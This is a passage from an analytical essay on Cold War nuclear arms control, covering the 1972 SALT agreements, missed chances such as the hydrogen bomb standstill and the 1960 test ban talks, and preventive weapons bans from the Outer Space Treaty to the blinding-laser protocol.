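The third rival explanation is détente, the easing of relations between Washington and Moscow. According to *Negotiating from Weakness, 1969–1975*, a chapter in a biography of the Pentagon's SALT delegate Paul Nitze, Nixon and Kissinger wanted a deal as part of détente and cared little about the details. In early May 1972 Nixon said of SALT, "I couldn't care less about it." He had earlier tried to trade progress in the talks for Soviet help in Vietnam, and in spring 1972 he repeatedly considered giving up the Moscow summit and the agreements to avoid humiliation in the war.

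Détente best explains why the agreements came in May 1972. Nixon nearly cancelled the signing over Vietnam, so he was not responding to a threshold in the number of warheads. But détente explains little about what the agreements contained, since many other agreements would have served it equally well. Congress explains most of the ABM Treaty, and competition explains why the agreements did not limit MIRVs.

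Large arsenals still mattered because they made unequal limits easier to accept. Nixon would hardly have accepted 1,054 land-based missiles against the Soviets' 1,618 if a gap of 564 could have decided a war. Parity mattered at least as much, because the Soviets had refused to discuss a ceiling until they were close to matching the United States.

### A system stopped early and a system frozen late

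Nixon and Brezhnev signed the ABM Treaty and the Interim Agreement on the same day in May 1972. The ABM Treaty stopped missile defences before either country had deployed them widely. The Soviet Union had one system, around Moscow, with about 60 interceptors, and the United States was still building its first. The Army finished that site, in North Dakota, in 1975 and shut it down within months, after Congress voted to stop paying for it. The Interim Agreement, by contrast, froze launchers after the Americans had finished building theirs and the Soviets had overtaken them.

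The same governments passed up a ban on MIRVs, which they could also have stopped early. The Americans were ahead in MIRVs, had nearly finished testing them and expected to gain from them. They were probably ahead in missile defence too, but Congress would not pay for it, so they had less to lose by giving it up.

The ABM Treaty counts against the idea that rivals can limit a weapon only after building it in quantity. But it may still have depended on large arsenals of offensive missiles, because those arsenals made a national defence look hopeless. If each side had owned only 50 missiles with one warhead each, and 200 interceptors could have covered the whole country, a defender could have fired four interceptors at each incoming warhead. Even if each interceptor had only a 50 percent chance of success, the defender would have stopped about 47 of the 50 warheads. Missile defences would then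 have been very valuable, and a treaty to stop them would have been much harder to reach.

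## Were earlier chances missed?

When the United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defences in the 1972 ABM Treaty, they already had thousands of offensive warheads, so the treaty doesn't show what they would have agreed to with a few dozen. A limit they nearly agreed on in the 1940s or 1950s would be better evidence. If they could have agreed on even one while their arsenals were small, then large arsenals were not necessary for arms control.

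### A test for a missed opportunity

Almost every failed negotiation looks like a missed opportunity to somebody. To count as one here, a case has to meet five conditions:

- Somebody in government had made a concrete proposal.
- The leader who received it had the power to adopt it.
- The rival would probably have accepted.
- Each side could have checked on the other with the means available at the time.
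- A small change from what happened would have been enough, such as a different date or a memorandum that reached the president. Replacing Stalin is too large a change.

A case can look fairly good on each of the five conditions and still be unlikely to meet them all. If each condition had an independent 70 percent chance of being met, all five would be met only 17 percent of the time. In practice the conditions are not independent, since good verification makes a deal easier to accept.

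The likely Soviet response is usually the hardest to judge, because historians have far more American documents than Soviet ones. Zaidi and Dafoe say they focus on the United States partly for this reason.

### Stimson's approach to Moscow, 1945

Secretary of War Henry Stimson sent President Truman a memorandum on 11 September 1945, five weeks after Hiroshima. He suggested approaching the Soviet Union directly, after talking to the British, rather than through a large international conference. The United States might offer to stop making and improving bombs if Britain and the Soviet Union did the same. It might also lock away the bombs it had, with a promise that nobody would use one unless all three governments agreed. Stimson thought Soviet suspicion would grow if the Americans negotiated while showing off the bomb.

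The cabinet discussed the idea on 21 September, Stimson's last day in office, and split. Truman decided to consult Britain and Canada first, and in November the three governments called for a United Nations commission.

Truman could have opened talks with Stalin that autumn. In a sense his government did so in December, when Secretary of State Byrnes went to Moscow and Stalin agreed to the commission. Byrnes left the passages about stages out of his first proposal, which upset Truman, and Byrnes had to put them back. An earlier and friendlier visit might have improved the atmosphere, but the two governments would still have had to agree on what each would give up and when.

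Stimson wrote almost nothing in his memorandum about how to verify compliance. In 1945 neither the United States nor the Soviet Union had made much fissile material, so accounting for it would never again be so easy, but inspectors would still have had to enter the Soviet Union. Zaidi and Dafoe find it hard to imagine any monitoring that would have given the Americans enough information without seeming to threaten the Soviet Union's existence.

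Drawing partly on Craig and Radchenko's work, they also conclude that Stalin did not much fear the bomb or an arms race and thought he could catch up. He used "scientific exchange" to mean getting information out of the Americans. His bomb programme was already under way when Stimson wrote. According to the Wilson Center, a UN committee unanimously passed an arms reduction resolution in December 1946 that included most of Molotov's changes, but it did not require Stalin to give up anything.

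Many American officials were in no hurry to bargain because they expected their nuclear monopoly to last. One war plan assumed that it would probably continue until 1956. General Groves compared American industry to an automobile and Soviet industry to an oxcart.

When Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure overdetermined, they mean that several obstacles were each large enough to prevent agreement, so removing one would not have helped. Clearer policymaking in Washington would probably have made no difference. They list some changes that might have:

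- The Soviet Union accepts a junior position in the world, perhaps because Stalin dies in the autumn of 1945, as the historian Vladislav Zubok has speculated.
- The two countries' interests in Europe and Asia conflict less.
- They are equal in both conventional and nuclear forces, which makes a symmetrical bargain easier to find.
- Leaders care far more about the long-term danger of an arms race.
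- The United States stops the Soviet programme by force or coercion.

These are not small changes, and none of them requires many bombs. The third would also help explain 1972, but it concerns equality rather than size.

Stimson's approach therefore fails the test, mainly because of Stalin. It might still have been worth trying. Truman would have lost some diplomatic leverage, but he would have learned something about Soviet intentions before positions hardened.

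### The hydrogen bomb standstill, 1949 to 1952

In September 1949 the United States detected the first Soviet atomic test from its radioactive debris. The Atomic Energy Commission then asked its scientific advisers, chaired by Oppenheimer, whether to rush to build a hydrogen bomb. Nobody yet knew how to make one. The advisers thought a determined effort had a better than even chance of succeeding within five years, and all eight who attended the meeting hoped the bomb would not be developed. The physicist Herbert York quotes much of their report in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* (1975).

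They disagreed about what to do. Six of them wanted the United States to renounce the weapon whatever the Soviets did. Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi wanted the United States to invite other countries to pledge not to develop such weapons. They thought the pledge could work "even without control machinery", because other countries could probably detect a test and the United States had enough atomic bombs to retaliate if somebody cheated.

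A government also could not rely on a hydrogen bomb without testing it, however much theoretical work it did in secret. The advisers wrote that only a full explosion would show whether a design worked, and that many explosions might be needed.

In a 1982 essay in The New York Review of Books, McGeorge Bundy, who had been national security adviser to Kennedy and Johnson, outlined a specific treaty based on this opinion. The United States and the Soviet Union would have agreed not to test any thermonuclear device large enough for its debris to enter the international atmosphere. The treaty would not have required the Soviet Union to admit inspectors.

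The treaty would have had to define carefully what it banned, because the advisers themselves supported tests of "boosted" bombs, in which a little fusion makes a fission explosion more efficient. A limit on explosive power would have been simpler than a ban on fusion, but it would have had to be fairly high, because the largest American fission bomb, tested in November 1952, yielded 500 kilotons. That was more than the Soviet thermonuclear device of 1953, so a ceiling of one megaton would have banned the real hydrogen bombs but allowed the Soviet device.

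#### Why Truman never considered it

Truman appointed Acheson, Lilienthal and the defence secretary, Louis Johnson, to advise him. Their final meeting with him, on 31 January 1950, lasted seven minutes. Truman asked whether the Russians could build the weapon, heard that they could, and said there was no choice.

Bundy thinks this was the right answer to the question Truman's advisers had put to him. If the United States had held back alone and the Soviets then tested a hydrogen bomb, no president could have survived the political damage. But nobody had shown Truman the option of a mutual ban. The staff had not studied it, and nobody had asked Fermi or Rabi to say more. Oppenheimer seems to have understood the idea, but he told George Kennan, the State Department's chief planner, that any scheme less strict than the 1946 plan would cause too much argument to be approved in time.

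Secrecy made this worse, because Kennan was advising on the decision without knowing how many atomic bombs his country had. Truman also wanted to decide before a public debate began, so nobody had much time to improve on a two-page recommendation.

#### The attempt to postpone the first test

In 1952 the idea returned in a stronger form. Oppenheimer chaired a State Department panel on disarmament whose members included Vannevar Bush and Allen Dulles, the deputy director of the CIA. Bundy was its secretary, so he was not a detached judge of its merits thirty years later. The panel met Paul Nitze and other officials on 6 May, according to the State Department's *Minutes of Meeting With the Panel of Consultants on Disarmament* (1952). That month it agreed to propose postponing the first hydrogen bomb test, planned for 1 November.

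The panel argued that a successful test would prove to the Soviets that the weapon was possible and make them work harder on their own version. It also argued that hydrogen bombs might favour the Soviets, because the United States and its allies had more big cities to lose, and that the American lead in atomic bombs was large enough to make a delay safe. Bush added that a test three days before a presidential election would commit a new president to a more dangerous world.

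Nitze replied that the Soviets could use the pause to catch up and then test. He doubted that the United States could always monitor a ban from outside, and he hoped that an American lead might frighten Moscow into a disarmament agreement.

The first of these objections was the most serious, but its force depends on how much the United States stood to lose if the Soviets cheated. York later compared the two programmes and concluded that even if the Americans had done nothing until the first Soviet thermonuclear test, they would have had time to match it. Being cheated would then have done them fairly little harm. If that harm was a quarter as large as the benefit of a successful ban, the same calculation as for disarming first shows that a ban was worth trying if the chance of the Soviets keeping their word was above 20 percent.

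Acheson and Robert Lovett, by then defence secretary, dismissed the proposal in October. Lovett suggested destroying the papers about it. Truman never saw the panel's report, and the test went ahead. The explosion yielded about 10 megatons and destroyed the island where the device stood.

#### Would Stalin have agreed?

Andrei Sakharov, the physicist who did most to design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, doubted that an earlier chance had been missed. He wrote in his memoirs that Stalin and his police chief, Lavrentii Beria, understood what the weapon could do and that nothing would have stopped them from building it. He thought they would have seen American restraint as either a trick or stupidity, and exploited it.

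Sakharov knew the Soviet programme, and by the time he wrote he had no reason to flatter the government. But in 1950 he was a young physicist and was not present when Stalin made his decisions. His doubt also applies more to a unilateral American gesture than to a treaty that let either side resume testing as soon as the other did.

The known dates fit more than one interpretation. Sakharov's group began work on its design in 1948, well before Truman's decision. The Soviet government ordered the device built on 26 February 1950, less than four weeks after his announcement. Truman may have sped up the Soviet effort, but the Soviets were clearly interested already. Bundy complained that neither government had asked the other about a ban, though he found no sign that the Soviets had hesitated and did not claim that Stalin would have accepted one.

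Stalin died in March 1953, four months after the American test. Postponing the test until the spring would have put the question to Eisenhower and to a less secure Soviet leadership that wanted calmer relations with the West. That makes the delay more attractive in hindsight, but nobody arguing for it in 1952 could have counted on Stalin's death. The new Soviet leaders also let their own test go ahead that August.

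The standstill could have been verified better than any other proposal made before satellites, at least by the Americans. Soviet equipment was probably not good enough to analyse the debris from the American test, though an open society would have found it hard to keep a 10-megaton explosion secret. The proposal fails because the Soviets were unlikely to accept it, and in 1949 it also needed a much larger change in American politics than another memorandum could have produced.

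### The 1955 talks: Prisoner's Dilemma or Deadlock?

By May 1955 the Soviets had accepted Western troop ceilings and much of the Western timetable, and the Americans then stopped supporting their own offers. One explanation is that both governments wanted an agreement but each feared the other would cheat. *Cooperation Theory and Disarmament Negotiations in the 1950s* (Evangelista, 1990) argues from declassified papers that the American government did not want an agreement.

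Game theorists distinguish these situations by how a government ranks the four possible results. Here is the American ranking in each, with 4 as the best:

| Result | Prisoner's Dilemma | Deadlock |
|---|---|---|
| The Soviets disarm and the Americans keep arming | 4 | 4 |
| Both disarm | 3 | 2 |
| Both keep arming | 2 | 3 |
| The Americans disarm and the Soviets keep arming | 1 | 1 |

In both games the Americans do better by arming, whatever the Soviets do. The games differ in the middle two rows. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, both governments end up with a result each likes less than an agreement, while in Deadlock a government that prefers an arms race to an agreement gets the arms race.

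If inspectors could catch all cheating immediately, the outcomes in the first and last rows would be impossible, because neither side could arm while the other disarmed. A government in a Prisoner's Dilemma would then choose to disarm, but one in Deadlock would go on arming, so better inspection solves only the Prisoner's Dilemma.

Repeated dealings work in a similar way. A government that cheats gains once and then loses the benefits of the agreement in every later round. If it values each round at a fraction δ of the one before, it will keep the agreement when

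(gain from cheating once) ≤ (loss per later round) × δ/(1 − δ).

If we treat the ranks in the table as amounts, the gain from cheating in a Prisoner's Dilemma is 4 − 3 = 1 and the loss when the agreement ends is 3 − 2 = 1, so an agreement can last if δ is at least one half. In Deadlock the loss is 2 − 3 = −1, which means the player is better off once the agreement ends, so it can't last however patient the player is. For the same reason, Tit-for-Tat, the strategy of cooperating first and then copying the rival's last move, can't produce cooperation if one player prefers the arms race. Many scholars in the 1980s recommended this strategy for arms control.

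Evangelista blames domestic pressure to build weapons, a factor left out of models that treat a government as a single person. His evidence includes the defence secretary's June 1955 memorandum on Stassen's plan. Reagan administration officials refused to release much of it in 1982, and Evangelista got the full text only in 1989.

The American response to a smaller proposal fits his account. In March 1955 Thomas Murray, a member of the Atomic Energy Commission, urged Eisenhower to consider a worldwide moratorium on large thermonuclear tests. On 25 May, two weeks after the Soviets proposed ending all tests, Secretary of State John Foster Dulles approved a paper concluding that such a moratorium would be in the American interest only as part of a complete disarmament agreement.

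#### Replies to Evangelista

Historians working from British and American archives doubt that the two sides were ever as close as Evangelista suggests. British officials had planned the Western concessions partly to test whether the Soviets were sincere, and did not expect to have to carry them out. This makes Deadlock more plausible on the Western side, and it means that less was lost when the talks collapsed than the published offers suggest.

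The Soviets may have been bluffing as well. Khrushchev told the Central Committee in July 1955 that the May proposals let the Soviet Union take the initiative. Yet he then cut his forces from about 5.8 million men in 1955 to 3.6 million by the end of the decade, without a treaty. He probably did want smaller armies, but it is unclear whether he would have accepted intrusive inspection to get them.

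Deep distrust can also look like Deadlock. If American officials were certain that the Soviets would cheat, "both disarm" was not a result they could choose, and they would refuse an agreement they might have liked in principle. One way to distinguish the two is to ask whether perfect inspection would have changed their minds. By December, Stassen's own group thought that any substantial disarmament would harm American interests, which suggests that inspection would not have changed them. But that was seven months after the Soviet offer, and opinions may have hardened.

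The ranking also depends on the proposal. Since Stassen's group still wanted to stabilise forces, the United States could have been in Deadlock over disarmament but in a Prisoner's Dilemma over a freeze. Neither side proposed a freeze that the other could check.

The 1955 talks easily meet the first condition, since the proposals ran to many pages, and Eisenhower could have pursued them. But they were not a missed chance, because his government did not want an agreement and nobody could have verified a complete ban on nuclear weapons. Better diplomacy that summer would not have solved either problem. Much of the American reluctance came from a twelve-to-one lead in warheads, which an agreement would have given up.

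### The test moratorium and the Paris summit, 1958 to 1960

The Soviets returned to the issue of nuclear testing in 1957. On 7 June they agreed to have monitoring stations on their territory, and they later suggested a halt of two or three years. In December the National Security Council's executive secretary circulated a report by Stassen that took up the offer (Lay 1957, *Memorandum From Lay to the NSC*). Stassen proposed a two-year halt from September 1958, after the next American tests, with eight to twelve stations in each country. Scientists had told him they could keep their laboratories together for that long.

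The report also quoted Llewellyn Thompson, the American ambassador in Moscow, who believed the Soviets "genuinely seek a first step agreement on disarmament". Thompson thought the West's latest package was so one-sided that its rejection had proved nothing. The Western governments had also declared the package's parts inseparable.

Eisenhower's other advisers opposed Stassen's plan in January 1958, and it went no further, but most of what it proposed happened anyway. On 31 March the Soviet government announced that it would stop testing if the other nuclear powers did. That spring Eisenhower's science adviser, James Killian, argued that more testing would help the Soviets more than the Americans. After a rush of tests on both sides, all three nuclear powers had stopped by early November. This chance was not really missed, since the powers kept up the halt for nearly three years, though with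 no treaty and no stations in the Soviet Union.

The test moratorium also did little to limit the number of weapons. The American stockpile roughly tripled between 1958 and 1961 because factories could keep building designs that already worked.

#### From a complete ban to a partial one

Experts from both sides met in Geneva in the summer of 1958 and agreed that a network of about 170 control posts around the world could detect most explosions down to five kilotons. Formal talks opened there on 31 October. At first the Americans insisted on linking a test ban to progress on wider disarmament. Early in 1959 they prepared to drop the link, reasoning that they could always withdraw if the Soviets obstructed the controls, as the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Among Principals of Geneva Test Group* records.

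The technical agreement did not last. New American data suggested that underground tests were harder to tell from earthquakes than the experts had believed. Then the physicist Albert Latter calculated that a bomb exploded in a very large cavity might produce a seismic signal up to 300 times weaker. At that rate a 20-kiloton test would look like one of about 67 tons. Nobody had dug such a hole, and digging one secretly would have been very hard, but opponents of a ban now had a respectable argument. The cavity theory made secret testing look easy, and McDonnell finds that nuclear rivals cooperate best when cheating is hard to hide.

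In February 1960 the Americans tried to get around the problem by proposing a treaty that would ban tests in the atmosphere and under water, and underground tests above a seismic magnitude of 4.75, or roughly 20 kilotons. In March the Soviets accepted on the condition that everybody also stopped smaller underground tests during a joint research programme. Eisenhower and Macmillan agreed to a voluntary pause on the smaller tests, but for a shorter time than the Soviets wanted. The leaders were to deal with the remaining issues, including the number of inspections, in Paris in May.

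On 1 May the Soviets shot down an American U-2. Eisenhower had personally approved the flight and set that day as its deadline. At the Paris summit, Khrushchev demanded an apology, Eisenhower refused, and the meeting collapsed before they had discussed nuclear testing. Eisenhower later told his science adviser, George Kistiakowsky, that the affair had ruined his efforts to end the Cold War.

#### How close were they?

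Cancelling a flight would have been a very small change. Both leaders expected a text and had staked their reputations on it, and the remaining disagreements were narrower than in any earlier talks.

The two sides were still far apart on the number of inspections and had not settled who would staff the control posts. Eisenhower had eight months left in office and needed two-thirds of the Senate to approve a treaty that the Pentagon and the Atomic Energy Commission disliked. Khrushchev was angry about Berlin and faced Chinese criticism for dealing with the West at all.

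The Geneva talks resumed after the Paris summit but made no progress. In March 1961 the Soviets demanded that a committee of three, one of them from the Soviet bloc, run the control system, which would have given the Soviets a veto. Perhaps the U-2 affair had turned Khrushchev against an agreement, or perhaps he had never meant to let inspectors in, and negotiations at Paris would have exposed this a year sooner. The Soviet evidence is mostly his public statements and memoirs, and it does not settle the question. Without the U-2 affair, an agreement in principle at Paris seems fairly likely, but a ratified treaty seems less likely than not.

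### What the verdicts mean for the arsenals

| Condition | Stimson's approach, 1945 | Hydrogen bomb standstill, 1949–52 | Disarmament talks, 1955 | Test ban, 1958–60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete proposal | In outline | In outline in 1949, firmer in 1952 | Yes | Yes |
| Leader able to adopt it | Yes | Yes, at a high political price | Yes, but unwilling | Yes, if the Senate agreed |
| Rival likely to accept | No | Probably not under Stalin | No, since Washington was reluctant | Possibly |
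| Workable check | No | Yes, for large tests | No | Above ground yes, underground partly |
| Small change enough | No | Doubtful | No | Perhaps |

The test ban under negotiation in 1960 comes closest to a missed chance, but it is not the best case for deciding whether arsenals had to be large before arms control was possible, because the United States already had more than 18,000 warheads. The Soviet Union had fewer than 2,000, so a treaty would have shown that both arsenals did not have to be large. It would also have restrained strategic weapons more than the 1963 treaty did, because neither side could have tested a new warhead of several hundred kilotons, even underground. But it would not have capped the number of missiles or bombers.

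A hydrogen bomb standstill would have been much stronger evidence that arms control could come before large arsenals. In 1949 the United States had 170 bombs and the Soviet Union had one. Both governments wanted the hydrogen bomb, and neither had built it. If Stalin would have agreed to a standstill, the claim that arms control required large arsenals is wrong. The best available guess is that he would have refused, but it rests largely on one physicist's memoirs and on what historians know of Stalin's habits. A record of Stalin discussing a mutual test ban with Beria could strengthen or overturn that guess.

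These four cases therefore don't refute the claim, but they give it little support. If small arsenals had been the obstacle, we would expect officials to have rejected limits because they had too few weapons to tolerate some cheating by the other side. Instead, the Americans mostly objected to giving up their lead, and Stalin was determined to end it. Both objections would have been weaker if the two sides had had equal arsenals, even small ones.

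## Limits agreed before weapons were deployed

American and Soviet leaders never discussed a hydrogen bomb standstill, but governments signed other limits on weapons they had not yet built. If one of these limits had covered a strategic weapon that both superpowers wanted, it would refute the claim that arsenals had to come before arms control.

A preventive limit is a restraint that governments agree on before they have deployed a weapon in quantity. When they sign, the weapon may be only an idea, a few prototypes, or a small working force, like the missile defences the superpowers had when they signed the ABM Treaty. An idea is usually the easiest to give up, because a prototype already has engineers and a budget behind it, and a working force also has war plans that depend on it.

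| Agreement | What existed at signature | Checks | Record since |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antarctic Treaty, 1959 | Nothing | Inspection of any station | Kept |
| Ban on nuclear weapons in orbit, 1967 | Soviet prototypes of a related missile | None in orbit | No known warhead in orbit |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 (countries without the bomb) | Nothing, or research | International inspectors | Mostly kept |
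| Seabed Treaty, 1971 | Nothing | Each country's own observation | Kept |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Weapons and factories | Complaint to the UN Security Council | Large secret Soviet breach |
| Environmental Modification Convention, 1977 | Cloud seeding | Complaint to the UN Security Council | Kept |
| Protocol on blinding lasers, 1995 | Prototypes | None | Mostly kept |

### Antarctica, the seabed and the weather

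When the Antarctic Treaty was signed in 1959, no country had weapons in Antarctica or much reason to take them there. The treaty lets its original members inspect any station at any time. The Soviet Union accepted this while it was still negotiating over how many inspectors could enter its own territory. Inspectors could learn little from Soviet stations in Antarctica, which fits Coe and Vaynman's argument that governments resist inspections because inspectors might also see things they weren't sent to check.

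In the seabed talks, the superpowers reversed their usual positions. The Soviet Union wanted to ban all military installations on the ocean floor and allow inspections, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022). The United States refused because it considered its underwater surveillance sensors essential, and it argued that a nuclear base on the seabed would be too large to hide. The treaty therefore bans only weapons of mass destruction, beyond 12 miles from the coast, and leaves each country to check the others' compliance itself. Neither side gave up much, because missiles fixed to the seabed lack the mobility of missiles on submarines.

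The 1977 convention bans hostile changes to the environment with "widespread, long-lasting or severe effects". American aircraft had seeded clouds over Laos and Vietnam from 1967 to 1972, hoping to prolong the rainy season and turn supply trails to mud. A crude capability existed, but a few extra weeks of rain might not have met the convention's threshold, and nobody knew how to steer a hurricane or set off an earthquake.

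### The spread of the bomb, and germ weapons

The Non-Proliferation Treaty demanded more, since some members gave up a weapon they had seriously considered. Sweden, for example, had spent years on bomb research before it signed. In the 1960s many people expected 25 to 30 countries to have nuclear weapons within a few decades, but today nine do. Scharre and Lamberth count North Korea as the only country to have withdrawn from the treaty, while India, Pakistan and Israel never joined.

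It is unclear how many of the others would have built bombs without the treaty, since many had an American or Soviet promise of protection. The United States and the Soviet Union kept their own weapons while pressing everyone else to do without, so the treaty's success provides little evidence about whether two rivals can restrain themselves.

The Biological Weapons Convention was only partly preventive. The United States had made germ weapons until President Nixon ended the programme in 1969. The Soviet Union was building up a second generation of germ weapons when it signed the convention, and continued in secret into the 1990s. The convention provided no inspectors, and a country that suspected cheating could only complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Satellites were little help, because a germ weapons plant can look much like a vaccine factory.

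### Do governments ban only what they do not want?

Most of these treaties may have worked because nobody wanted the weapons. Scharre and Lamberth partly agree, observing that many successful bans cover weapons that are not particularly effective. But because this is easy to say about any ban afterwards, a fair test needs evidence from before the agreement of whether anyone wanted the weapon, such as budgets, prototypes and requests from officers.

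It also helps to separate two meanings of "want". Suppose a weapon gives its owner an advantage v and costs c, and a rival's copy does harm h. A government that expects no rival copy will build the weapon if v > c. It will prefer a ban to a world in which both sides have the weapon if

h + c > v.

If v is 5, c is 2 and h is 6, a government gains 3 by building alone and loses 3 if both build. It wants the weapon, and it also wants a ban that both sides keep. But if v is less than c, nobody would build the weapon anyway, so a ban achieves nothing. The sceptic claims that nearly all successful preventive bans are of this second kind.

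### Bombs in orbit

Most American experts thought satellites were a bad place to keep bombs. A satellite in low orbit circles the Earth in about 90 minutes while the planet turns beneath it, so it is usually too far from any particular country to strike it. If each satellite can reach its target 5 percent of the time, a government needs 800 satellites to keep 40 warheads ready to hit 40 air bases, while 40 missiles in silos could do the same.

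Buono (2025), in *The Province of All Mankind*, traces this scepticism to a 1946 study. In 1955 a National Security Council report called satellites "a poor choice" for attacking targets on Earth. Three years later Donald Quarles, by then deputy defence secretary, forbade the Air Force even to plan for orbital bombing.

Others were more interested in orbital weapons. Two Air Force generals, Curtis LeMay and Donald Putt, objected to Quarles's order, and Eisenhower later allowed preliminary research. The Air Force commissioned studies such as *Earth Satellite Weapon System*, and RAND spent two years on the subject. Thomas Schelling thought that orbiting bombs might help deter a surprise attack and that opponents had not considered the idea on its merits. Soviet engineers began work on one orbital missile in March 1961 and another in April 1962.

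In May 1962 President Kennedy set up a committee on space negotiations. It unanimously advised him to oppose a separate ban on nuclear weapons in space, according to Porteous (2025), in *Modern arms control verification for the Outer Space Treaty*. American equipment could not detect a warhead in orbit, and officials did not want foreign inspectors near their secret spy satellites. Kennedy asked whether the United States had to insist on inspection "on all subjects". Porteous describes this as a rejection of the committee's advice. In Buono's account, Kennedy was ready to accept the advice but first wanted the committee to study a simple declaration without inspectors.

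The Joint Chiefs of Staff still objected. They thought orbital weapons might soon compete with missiles, and that a ban would give the Soviets a "free period" to develop them in secret. That October, Kennedy decided in favour of a declaration. The Soviets at first tied the idea to the removal of American foreign bases. In September 1963 a Soviet diplomat privately told Raymond Garthoff of the State Department that Moscow had been "very wary" of inspections, and Garthoff replied that the United States would not ask for any. The Soviet foreign minister, Gromyko, soon publicly proposed a ban. The UN General Assembly adopted the ban as a resolution in October, and the 1967 treaty made it binding.

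Porteous traces the ban on orbiting bombs to Starfish Prime, an American test in July 1962. The 1.4-megaton explosion, 400 kilometres up, damaged or destroyed eight of the 24 satellites then in orbit. The Outer Space Institute's *Handle with Care* (2026) also attributes the ban to the harm from nuclear tests. But this harm explains the 1963 ban on testing in space better than the ban on orbiting bombs, which damage nothing unless they explode. Buono thinks the biggest American gain was Soviet acceptance of spy satellites. Kennedy had been trying to persuade the world that some military satellites were peaceful, which would have been harder if others had carried bombs.

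The Soviet Union found one good military use for an orbital weapon. A normal intercontinental missile rises to about 800 miles, where a radar can see it from roughly 2,600 miles away. The Soviet missile went into a low orbit, about 100 miles up, and fired a rocket to bring the warhead down before it completed a circuit. At that height, the curve of the Earth hid it from radar until it was about 900 miles away, or three minutes from arrival. It could also come from the south, where the United States had no early-warning radars.

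About nine months after the treaty was signed, McNamara described this fractional orbital bombardment system (FOBS) to reporters (US Department of Defense, *News Conference of Secretary of Defense Robert S. McNamara*, 1967). He said the United States had looked at such a weapon years earlier and decided it did not need one. The Soviet version was too inaccurate to destroy missile silos, but it might have caught American bombers on the ground. McNamara saw no advantage in leaving the warhead up for several orbits, because that would give the Americans more warning and a chance to destroy it.

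The Johnson administration said publicly that the Soviet Fractional Orbital Bombardment System (FOBS) did not violate the Outer Space Treaty, according to The Space Review. Moscow argued that the missile never completed an orbit. The Soviets built 18 silos and activated the first unit in August 1969 (Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The FOBS of War*).

The orbital ban therefore mostly supports the sceptic. It stopped a weapon that few senior officials valued but allowed the version with a clear purpose. Still, in 1962 the Joint Chiefs and the Soviet designers were not sure that orbiting bombs would always be useless, and the ban probably discouraged both governments from finding out.

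### Lasers that blind

Blinding lasers attracted more interest. Human Rights Watch (1995) named ten American programmes that May, while it was campaigning for a ban and the US government still opposed one. Five had produced prototypes, and some estimates put spending on research and testing at more than $400 million (Human Rights Watch). The military had sent two models to the Gulf War but did not use them there. An Army legal review found that one rifle-mounted laser could burn out retinas from up to 3,000 feet away (Laser Focus World's *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons*).

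Inter Press Service listed Britain, China, France, Germany, Israel, Russia and Ukraine as also doing research, though nobody was mass-producing the weapons. That spring the Chinese company Norinco exhibited a laser at an arms fair and advertised that it could injure people's eyesight. On 31 August the United States approved a contract for 50 prototypes of the rifle-mounted model, according to a second report by Human Rights Watch (1995).

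Six weeks later, governments meeting in Vienna adopted the ban, and the United States agreed to it. Human Rights Watch acknowledges in *HRW Questions US Laser Programs* (1998) that the Pentagon then cancelled several programmes. This is evidence against the idea that governments ban only weapons nobody wants.

But the ban covers only lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently. Armies may still use lasers that dazzle people temporarily, or that attack gunsights and other optics, even if they sometimes blind somebody by accident. The American military had always said that its lasers were for disrupting enemy optics, so it could keep that official purpose. Some programmes from before the ban continued as electronic countermeasures, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Optical warfare*. The $400 million figure covers tactical lasers in general, so it overstates what the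 Pentagon gave up.

Governments have therefore given up weapons that some of their own officers wanted and that already existed as prototypes, but none of these preventive bans covers a long-range weapon that both superpowers were eager to build. The ABM Treaty comes closest, but it was signed in 1972, when the offensive arsenals were already enormous. These cases disprove the general claim that rivals never limit a weapon before deploying it, but they are consistent with the narrower claim that arsenals had to come first for strategic weapons.

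### The balloon ban and the Collingridge dilemma

In 1899 delegates at a peace conference in The Hague agreed to a five-year ban on dropping projectiles from balloons. An American officer, William Crozier, had argued for the time limit. Balloons were then too inaccurate to be much use, he said, but they might later become precise enough to shorten wars. The ban lapsed, and when a second conference renewed it in 1907, Germany, France and Russia did not sign. Early in the First World War, a German airship bombed Liège and killed nine civilians. German air raids later killed about 1,400 people in Britain.

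The British academic David Collingridge described the general problem, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. A new technology is easy to control because few people depend on it, but nobody yet knows enough about its effects to say which controls it needs. By the time the harm is obvious, businesses and armies have come to rely on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive.

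Scharre and Lamberth find that banning a weapon before it is deployed is easier in some ways and harder in others. An army gives up a new weapon more easily when it has no units that rely on it and no officers pushing for it. But it may hesitate because the weapon could turn out to be decisive, and the public may not object until it has seen what the weapon does. The delegates of 1899 also guessed wrong about what to ban. They voted down a Russian proposal to ban submarines, which many of them thought would be useful only for defending coasts.

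An early ban can also fail because of its wording. The 1899 conference banned projectiles that spread poison gas. At Ypres in 1915, German soldiers opened 5,730 canisters of chlorine by hand, and their government pointed out that canisters were not projectiles. Scharre and Lamberth therefore recommend that early bans describe a weapon's purpose and leave out technical details, as the laser protocol does. But purpose is harder to prove than the shape of a shell. A time limit like Crozier's makes it less risky to sign a ban before knowing what the weapon can do, but it also frees governments from the ban just as the weapon becomes useful.

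The ban on bombs in orbit shows how an early agreement can become outdated. In 1963 Secretary of State Dean Rusk wrote that "unforeseen events" might require more assurance, and one of Kennedy's advisers said he would worry if 100 to 500 objects appeared in orbit. Porteous puts the number of tracked objects today at more than 48,600, but governments have never added inspections. The Pentagon planned a satellite that could approach others and might have carried a detector for nuclear material, but the project ran out of money during the Vietnam War.

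In 2024 the American national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said that Russia was developing a nuclear weapon to destroy satellites. President Putin denied it, and the Outer Space Treaty provides no way to settle the matter. The weapon would threaten communications and navigation systems that barely existed when diplomats wrote the treaty's ban on nuclear weapons in orbit.

Ignorance of the danger is not always the main obstacle to early arms control. Bohr and the Chicago scientists described the dangers of an atomic arms race before anyone had tested a bomb, and governments still failed to prevent one.

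### When early limits work

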